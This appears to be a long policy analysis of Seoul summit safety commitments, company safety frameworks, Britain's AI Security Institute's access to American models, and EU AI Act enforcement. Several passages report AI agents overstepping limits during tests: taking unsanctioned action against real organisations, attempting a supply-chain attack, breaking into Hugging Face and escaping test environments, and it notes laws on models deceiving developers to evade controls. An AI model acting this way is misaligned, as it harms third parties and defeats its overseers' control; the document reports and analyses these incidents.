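In a broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. For their safety frameworks, the experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D and Mistral an F. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies claim about themselves. Its panel ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest, as SaferAI did, but the two assessments are not fully independent because the institute used SaferAI's indicators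 and some of its evidence.

The Chinese companies Z.ai, a Seoul signatory, and Alibaba, which did not sign, both received a D- for safety frameworks, and neither has published one. The institute attributes their grades largely to Chinese regulation. Unlike Alibaba, Z.ai answered the survey, but signing in Seoul seems to have had little effect on its published safety rules.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

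In Seoul, the companies also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the usual safety report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). It published the report only later.

On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their letter, which TIME first reported, and the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they wanted the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testers, and to give a timetable for publishing safety evaluations.

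Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that AISI and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The parliamentarians were right that people cannot judge a model's safety from a report they have not seen, but Google also had a case. The Seoul text sets no deadline for such reports and does not define deployment, and Google had launched the model under the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". Companies were also to consider outside testing "as appropriate". It is unclear which government should have pursued the matter. Google, the signatory, is American, but the British press release listed it as "Google / Google DeepMind", and DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

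The parliamentarians could do little more than embarrass the company. Still, Google claimed to be complying and did not dismiss the commitments as irrelevant. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this kind of self-justification as evidence that a norm exists. xAI had behaved in much the same way in July. It had promised in its own framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports them. DeepMind was an easier target for the parliamentarians.

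### Rewriting the promise to stop

Companies can also weaken their frameworks after publishing them. xAI's February 2025 draft included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version in August did not. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. Google DeepMind replaced some precise thresholds with vaguer ones and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add compared with competitors' models. If every company reasons that way, each can use the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own. The researchers found no clear public justification for these changes, although the Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons.

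Anthropic made a more important change on 24 February 2026 and explained its reasons at length. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a promise, made in September 2023, to pause developing and deploying more capable models if the company could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic instead offered a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review.

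Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

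It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its promise to the British and South Korean governments. The pledge not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model is in the fourth of the eight parts, and companies could later change their approach to any part if they explained why, as Anthropic did. On a strict reading, companies could therefore revise even their most demanding promise from the day they made it, but "not to develop or deploy" more naturally leaves little room for an exception based on what rivals are doing.

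The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said they could support a slowdown, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms that outsiders could verify.

The companies faced the same prisoner's dilemma as the countries. The simultaneous promises that Britain and South Korea obtained in Seoul might have changed the calculation if each company had been confident that the others would stop too. But the two governments had no means of making the promises believable. Nobody was responsible for inspecting the companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba had promised nothing, and there was no penalty for continuing.

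Companies still restrict some releases. The Future of Life Institute notes that by 2026 companies had judged some of their models too dangerous to release without strong restrictions, and Anthropic at first gave only selected institutions access to Mythos. Anthropic's safety policy may have influenced that decision, though a company would also have commercial and legal reasons to keep a powerful hacking tool from criminals.

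### Seoul's part in American state law

Companies began publishing these frameworks before Seoul, and Britain was already influencing them. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. Before the Bletchley summit, British officials asked companies to publish their safety policies, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause. OpenAI adopted its framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first version a few days before the Seoul summit. The British government therefore could not credit the summit with three of the most important frameworks, and in its own press release it asked companies to publish "where they have not done so already".

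The clearest sign of the Seoul summit's influence is that Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published safety frameworks in February 2025, close to the deadline set in Seoul, and NVIDIA had followed by March. Some of them might have done so anyway, since the EU was then drafting a code of practice that would call for similar documents. But the timing is good evidence that the summit at least brought their decisions forward. Five of the seven companies were American, and their own government was not pressing them to publish.

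California and New York have now put some of the same ideas into law. Under California's SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the two state laws and the EU's AI Act.

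This links company practice to legislation, but Seoul's role is harder to prove. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice. They could as easily have been thinking of Anthropic's example in 2023 as of the Seoul promises in 2024. Direct proof would be a sponsor or committee citing the Seoul commitments to explain a clause of the bill. Without it, Seoul most plausibly helped indirectly. By the time California legislated in September 2025, the largest American developers normally published frameworks, so a law mandating them required less change than it would have two years earlier.

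State laws also go further than the commitments companies made in Seoul. None of the eight commitments covers reporting accidents to the authorities, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. California's SB 53 requires it to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York's limit is 72 hours. Under both laws, reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developers to get round their controls.

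Fines may not make the frameworks stronger. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and $1 million is a small sum for the largest developers. Because California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might also advise the company to promise less. xAI changed its thresholds after releasing a model, but if a company rewrites its framework before releasing a model that would have breached the old version, the state may have nothing left to enforce.

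## Whether British testing depends on American permission

Companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, so anyone who wants an independent view of a model has to test it. AISI does this testing for the British government. But the most capable models are mostly American, and in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had examined them.

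### How AISI gets a model

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the goodwill of the laboratories and that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. AISI is not an independent regulator. It describes itself as a directorate of a government department, and it cannot stop a release.

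Developers share models under voluntary agreements. AISI lists long-running work with OpenAI and Anthropic, a research agreement with Google DeepMind extended in December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. Under such agreements, AISI can receive a model before its public release, and for its most sensitive tests it also gets a version that ordinary customers never see. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the OpenAI models in AISI's latest published test had their safeguards disabled.

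Testers need the unguarded model to see what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards, and the guarded model to see how hard it is to get round them. A tester with only the guarded version may record a refusal and learn little about what the model can do.

AISI shares its findings with the developer, advises other parts of government, and publishes some of its findings. The public learns much less about which models AISI has received. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company could therefore refuse AISI access without the public knowing.

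AISI's budget of £66 million a year is several times that of CAISI, its American counterpart. AISI had recruited more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, six months after its launch. Its budget pays for evaluators and computing, but does not determine who gets access to an American model first.

### Joint tests, then a shutdown

Britain's access to American models began with the US government's support. In April 2024 the two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They ran joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

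Early access continued after President Trump took office. AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and in April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It directed agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with what MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* calls "other trusted partners". The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to require licences or advance clearance. But it would give the US government access before other partners, presumably including AISI.

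Later that month the US government went much further, ordering Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. AISI had tested both models before their release. Anthropic responded by suspending them for everyone. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer said the company had had less than 90 minutes to comply. Another defended the Americans, saying they had acted urgently because of security flaws and had no hidden agenda.

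A third peer said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. He asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models and said that the government had advised companies and regulators on how to protect themselves, but she did not offer the power he asked for.

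The two complaints need different remedies. A British statute might have delayed the launch in Britain, but it could not have released Anthropic from an American order. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, wrote that the loss of Fable caused "a major panic" among people outside the US who think about AI, and that they urged their governments to act. He also reported that AI was not a priority for Burnham, who was about to become prime minister.

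### Seventeen days in the autumn

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had access. British officials told the Financial Times that the exclusion pointed to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

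In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, AISI's director Henry de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. At the start of September, therefore, AISI could get OpenAI's newest model but not Anthropic's.

On 24 September Politico reported the White House request, in a story that CNA carried through Reuters. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. That would justify a delay of some weeks. The official also said "they're American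 companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model", a reason that would apply to every future model too.

It is hard to tell whether the policy was as old as the official claimed. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is consistent with the claim, since American agencies may have examined that model first, but Bloomberg treated the request as a change of policy.

The US government could have had a specific worry about British security. By the end of September AISI had disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on). But the American official did not mention this in the remarks that Stan reports, and OpenAI's agents had also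 broken into outside systems, so such accidents were no reason to trust American testers more than British ones.

The September request had less legal force than the June order, and the executive order had ruled out compulsory clearance. Even so, Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. The company said it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Developers had reason to take even a request seriously, because they had seen in June how quickly a government order could take a product off the market.

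The British government replied, in a statement carried by Business Standard, that AISI was still cooperating closely with Washington, other countries and the main developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials played down the effect of the request, and they were partly right. In July, a month after the block on foreign users, AISI and CAISI had published a joint evaluation of a Chinese model. AISI also evidently still felt free to criticise an American product. On 28 September, four days after the news of the request, it published results showing that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

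But the reply did not deny the request, and close cooperation is possible even if Washington decides when Britain sees a model. A company giving AISI a model that the White House had asked it to withhold would be better evidence of British independence, but nobody has reported such a case.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its position and American developers could again share models with AISI before release (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the news of the request and the return of access. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

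On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". This was weak evidence that access had resumed, because Argon is Google's model and the reported request concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. On 1 December AISI published test results for two OpenAI models, including the new GPT-6.2 Astra. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI had tested a version of Astra before release. AISI's access to OpenAI's models had therefore resumed in practice.

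There is less evidence that Anthropic has resumed giving AISI early access to its models. Koopman's article on Britain's G20 plans reported that the company had declined to do so for its latest model. AISI said in December that it planned further tests using other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A published pre-release test of a new Mythos model would largely settle the question.

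### How secure the access is now

The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports Narayan's warning that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had regained its access under the October arrangement by lobbying, and a different official or another security scare could take it away again.

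Delay could do nearly as much damage as refusal. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If British and American evaluators start together, AISI has 40 days to test it. If AISI has to wait for a 30-day American review, it has 10 days. That may be enough to run its standard tests, but it leaves the developer little time to fix anything AISI finds.

Congress could make the American review compulsory. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If AISI had to wait for a full 60-day review, the developer could release the model on the day AISI received it. The bill covers release, however, so a developer might still be able to give AISI the model during the review. British officials have an interest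 in making sure the bill explicitly allows this.

Two academics at the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, recommend that Britain negotiate intergovernmental guarantees of access. A written guarantee would at least make a withdrawal embarrassing and give Britain something to cite. But the 2024 agreement between the two institutes also provided for sharing access to models, and it did not prevent the request of September 2026.

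### What Britain can test without asking

AISI doesn't need anyone's consent to test an open-weight model. Once a developer publishes the weights, AISI can run the model on its own computers, try to remove the safeguards and keep testing for as long as it likes. Neither the developer nor the White House can take back a downloaded copy.

AISI found in 2026 that the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI could therefore learn a good deal about the American frontier models of a few months ago by testing models that anyone can download.

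A lag of a few months matters, though, because AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling every few months. If the doubling time is four months, the best closed models can handle tasks twice as long as those an open model four months behind can handle, and more than three times as long as those for a model seven months behind. AISI also could not have estimated the gap without testing the closed models.

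Britain would also rely on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. In their joint evaluation of July 2026, the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model's weights were not yet available, and because of how the company hosted it, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests (CAISI, 2026). They tested the American models with safeguards disabled, which the public versions do not allow. Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network on average, while the best American models nearly finished it. A British team with only public access could have run the Kimi K3 tests, but could not have tested the American models with safeguards disabled.

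AISI could also pay for access to a closed model once it is on sale. The model would refuse the same requests from AISI as from any other customer, so the results would give only a minimum estimate of its abilities. The developer could close AISI's account, or Washington could cut off all foreign users, as it did in June. AISI could not buy access to a model such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released only to selected American organisations, or to any system that a laboratory kept for its own research.

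The biggest loss would be time to prepare. After AISI's December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments urgently. If AISI had to wait until a model was on sale, such warnings would reach hospitals and banks after potential attackers had begun using it.

### The network of institutes

Other governments with AI institutes face the same difficulty, usually with weaker ties to the laboratories. Ten institutes, including AISI and CAISI, belong to the network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

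Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the American institute under President Biden, was the network's first chair. After she resigned, the members elected Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, as chair in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. Around the end of 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a move away from safety frameworks and towards comparing how governments evaluate AI.

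The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The US remained a member, and CAISI, the American institute, hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, explaining why it took part, CAISI said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it wanted practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It promised to keep advocating for US interests and noted that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of its own efforts.

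NAAIMES members completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is a guide for outside evaluators to running existing tests on a model automatically. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing tests that suit the question, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and keeping good records. The members built on an earlier guide from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

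These details can change what a government believes about a model. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use in a test changes the agent's measured ability, and also how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. Two institutes that set different limits could disagree about whether the same model is dangerous, and a common method would remove that disagreement.

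But the members left out most of the tests that bear on severe risk. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* lists the exclusions, which include red-teaming (in which experts try to make a model misbehave), tests of agents, and uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps a person do something difficult). At Seoul in 2024, ministers worried about models that might escape human oversight or help terrorists make weapons. An evaluator who followed the 2026 guide would still lack an agreed way to test for either risk.

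Members will work on agents next. That order seems natural because automated tests are easier to agree on. But AISI had joined an international exercise on testing agents a year earlier, in July 2025, so the first written guidance was narrower than what some institutes had already tried together.

This partly answers the question Keohane and Gilpin raise about institutions. The network has survived a change of government in the US, and Britain has taken over running it, much as Keohane would expect. But the work its members have agreed on so far is work that CAISI wanted, which fits Gilpin's view. A harder test would be whether the other nine members would use a document on agents or weapons that CAISI opposed.

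### Whether methods can spread without access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use Inspect, AISI's free testing platform. Australia agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on evaluation, and Germany issued a joint statement with it in June. None of this required an American company's consent, and an institute in Kenya, for example, can run Inspect on an open-weight model.

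Testing methods for the most capable models are harder to keep up to date without access to those models. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated company network for its December test, and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in the first time AISI used it. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every run. Evaluators with only the older model would have concluded that the network was secure, and might have recommended it to other countries as a hard test.

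AISI was cautious about the result because the network had no human defenders, some standard protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The ability to make such judgements also comes from practice on current models. AISI can publish its judgements, but an institute that copied its test without access to the newest models would soon be measuring the dangers of outdated ones.

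Losing access would probably also weaken Britain's claim to set testing methods. AISI appeals to other countries as a convener partly because it has seen models that other governments have not. If only American agencies had early access to the newest models, other countries might reasonably look to CAISI for the standard test, even though its budget is much smaller than AISI's.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want AISI to do more work that Washington cannot interrupt. They suggest that it help build a market for private testing firms in Britain, with Inspect as the common tool, and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. They think AISI is well suited to verification research because it comes from neither superpower. If researchers could check a developer's claims without taking possession of its model, Britain would need early access less. However, few such methods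 are ready, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly.

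## Whether rules made elsewhere can bind American AI companies

AISI gets American models by asking for them. A government can instead pass a law requiring every company that sells in its territory to, for example, test its models or report accidents. A British or European law of this kind has no direct force in California, but American companies may follow it there anyway if running one version of their business is cheaper than running two.

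### How one market's rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and later wrote a book about it. She noticed that the EU often sets rules for companies around the world without negotiating with any other government. For example, the EU required new phones sold there from the end of 2024 to have a USB-C charging socket, and Apple switched its new iPhones everywhere in 2023 instead of making a separate European phone. Other governments may then copy the rule into their own law. Companies that already comply sometimes encourage this, because their local rivals would have to bear the same cost.

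Bradford thinks a region's rules spread abroad only under five conditions. The market must be too big for companies to give up, and its regulators must have the staff and powers to enforce their rules. The rules must be strict, since a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too. Buyers must be unable to move out of the regulators' reach, so rules on consumer products spread more easily than rules on investors. It must also be difficult or costly for companies to make a separate product for the region.

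Frontier AI only partly meets the condition about market size. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Losing the European market would hurt the company, but far less than losing the American one.

The European Commission has legal powers over AI developers, while Britain's AISI has long experience of testing their models but cannot compel them to act. The EU's rules are also stricter, since Britain has no law aimed at frontier developers. But California's law now covers some of the same ground as the EU's, so part of what the EU requires is no longer an extra burden for companies subject to both.

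Most buyers, such as a hospital in Leeds, cannot move abroad to get a better model, although a multinational might buy access through its American subsidiary, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Regulators may also have more influence over the sellers than over the developers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Claude, Anthropic's model, through their cloud services and bill the customer (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). These companies have a lot of other business in Britain and Europe, so they would be less willing than Anthropic to defy a rule about which models they may sell.

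The last condition matters most, and whether it holds depends on the rule. A developer trains a model once and protects its weights once, so a rule about training or security affects customers everywhere. But the developer can easily release the model at different times in different places. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, two months after opening it to about 180 other countries and territories. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images excluded people and companies in the EU. A rule about when a company may release a model, or what the model must refuse to do, may therefore change little outside the territory that made the rule.

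### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every developer must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data.

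The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

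These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can sign the Code to show that it is obeying the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show that it is doing so in another way.

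OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to show its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Most of the leading American developers therefore accepted the safety chapter even though their government disliked European regulation. Although Mistral signed, by June 2026 it had still not published the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

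It is much harder to tell whether the Code changed what these companies do in America. Most had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and Meta published one without signing. The best evidence that it did would be a company doing something worldwide that only the EU required.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and a second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48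 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies, which weakens the complaint that the EU enforces its technology laws only against American ones.

The AI Office can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, it can run its own evaluation, for which the Act lets it request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it.

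The first serious dispute concerns accidents in the developers' own tests. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report, the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

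Both companies had answered the Commission by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Two American companies therefore explained events inside their own test environments to a European regulator. That goes further than anything the Seoul commitments produced, though the answers are confidential and may reveal little.

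In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

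Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these accidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as use.

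The companies could reply that Article 55 covers only models they have put on the market, and that a model they have never sold has no European customers to protect. If a court agreed, the Brussels effect would not reach the most worrying cases. A developer could use its most capable system privately, for instance to build the next one, and have no obligations to European regulators until it put a model on the market. If the courts uphold the Commission's reading, the law covers at least the accidents that reach Europe, although regulators would still learn of them only afterwards.

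### A company's decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has to choose between obeying a new rule and leaving the market. If it leaves, it loses its sales there but saves the cost of serving those customers. If it obeys, it pays the cost of complying, plus any penalty that its own government imposes for cooperating with a foreign rule. It complies when

*mR* > *C* + *P*

where *R* is annual sales in the market, *m* is the fraction of those sales left after the cost of serving customers, *C* is the annual cost of complying and *P* is the penalty at home.

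In filings for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic reported sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (IANS, *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*) and $33 billion in the first nine months (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). That makes $16.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at the same rate.

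The remaining figures are invented, though each market's share of sales is roughly based on the size of its economy. Suppose Britain accounts for 3% of sales, the EU for 12%, Japan for 3%, and Canada, South Korea and India for 2% each. Suppose also that the company keeps half of its sales revenue after the cost of serving customers. It would then lose $1 billion a year by leaving Britain, $4 billion by leaving the EU, and $8 billion by leaving all six markets.

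| What the rule demands | *C* + *P*, a year | Britain alone ($1bn) | EU alone ($4bn) | Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India ($8bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and incident reports | $0.1bn | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Testing that delays each release worldwide | $3bn | Leaves | Complies | Complies |
| The same testing, with a $3bn penalty at home | $6bn | Leaves | Leaves | Complies |
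| Abandoning the next model | $30bn | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

On these numbers, Britain alone can obtain paperwork but not a worldwide delay. The six markets together could obtain the delay despite an American penalty of up to $5 billion, but the EU alone could do so only if the penalty were no more than $1 billion. No coalition without the United States could make the company abandon its next model, because if America still provides two-thirds of sales, leaving every other market would cost about $11 billion, far less than the $30 billion cost of abandoning the model (last row).

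The company's finances could make it more cautious about leaving than this calculation implies. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, or about $3.9 billion a year at that rate, and losing the EU in this example would wipe out that profit. Mint also reports that the company has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, which give it a strong reason to keep its customers. But a developer that is short of computing capacity could lose very little by leaving, because it could sell Americans the capacity Europeans would have used.

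The developer's third choice is to stay and break the rule. On revenue of $67 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine of 3% comes to about $2 billion. That is less than the $3 billion cost of the worldwide delay, so the company would save money by breaking the rule even if it were certain to be fined. The maximum is also based on turnover in the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, which is 3% of its 2025 sales of nearly $4.6 billion. The Commission would therefore have to be willing to order a model off the market to make companies obey a costly rule.

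A fourth choice is to require tests only before a model goes on sale in Britain, which makes the rule easier to obey but less useful. A company could release the model in America first and in Britain a month later. It would lose little by this, so it would comply, but nobody outside Britain would be any safer. To change what happens in America, a British testing rule would have to allow sales in Britain only if the model was tested before its release anywhere. The joint market condition that LaForge and Orr propose would need the same clause.

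In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. Italy is about the same size as Britain, but it was applying EU law that other members might have enforced too. The changes came quickly and cost OpenAI little, and the main ones applied only in Italy or Europe.

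### Pressure from Washington

The penalty *P* is the hardest number to estimate. American officials have threatened countries more often than they have threatened companies for obeying those countries' rules. However, in August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen American technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to comply with foreign rules, and he named Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. His warning was aimed at the Brussels effect, since it would not apply to a company that followed the foreign rules only for foreigners. AI testing differs from censorship, but a similar warning could push developers to keep foreign safety rules out of their American business.

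Countries have responded differently to these threats. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India abolished its tax on online advertising the same year while it was seeking a trade deal. Both are in the table's six-market group, so the last column rests on the assumption that they would resist pressure over AI after giving way over taxes.

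The EU has been more stubborn. After the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from the country. The EU's AI Office still began enforcement in August 2026. Proceedings against two of America's most important AI companies would be a bigger provocation, and Bloomberg expects them to add to tensions with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

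Britain signed a Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States during Trump's state visit in September 2025, when the two governments advertised £150 billion of investment in Britain. That December, the press reported that Washington had suspended the deal, partly out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) still described it as reportedly on hold in July 2026.

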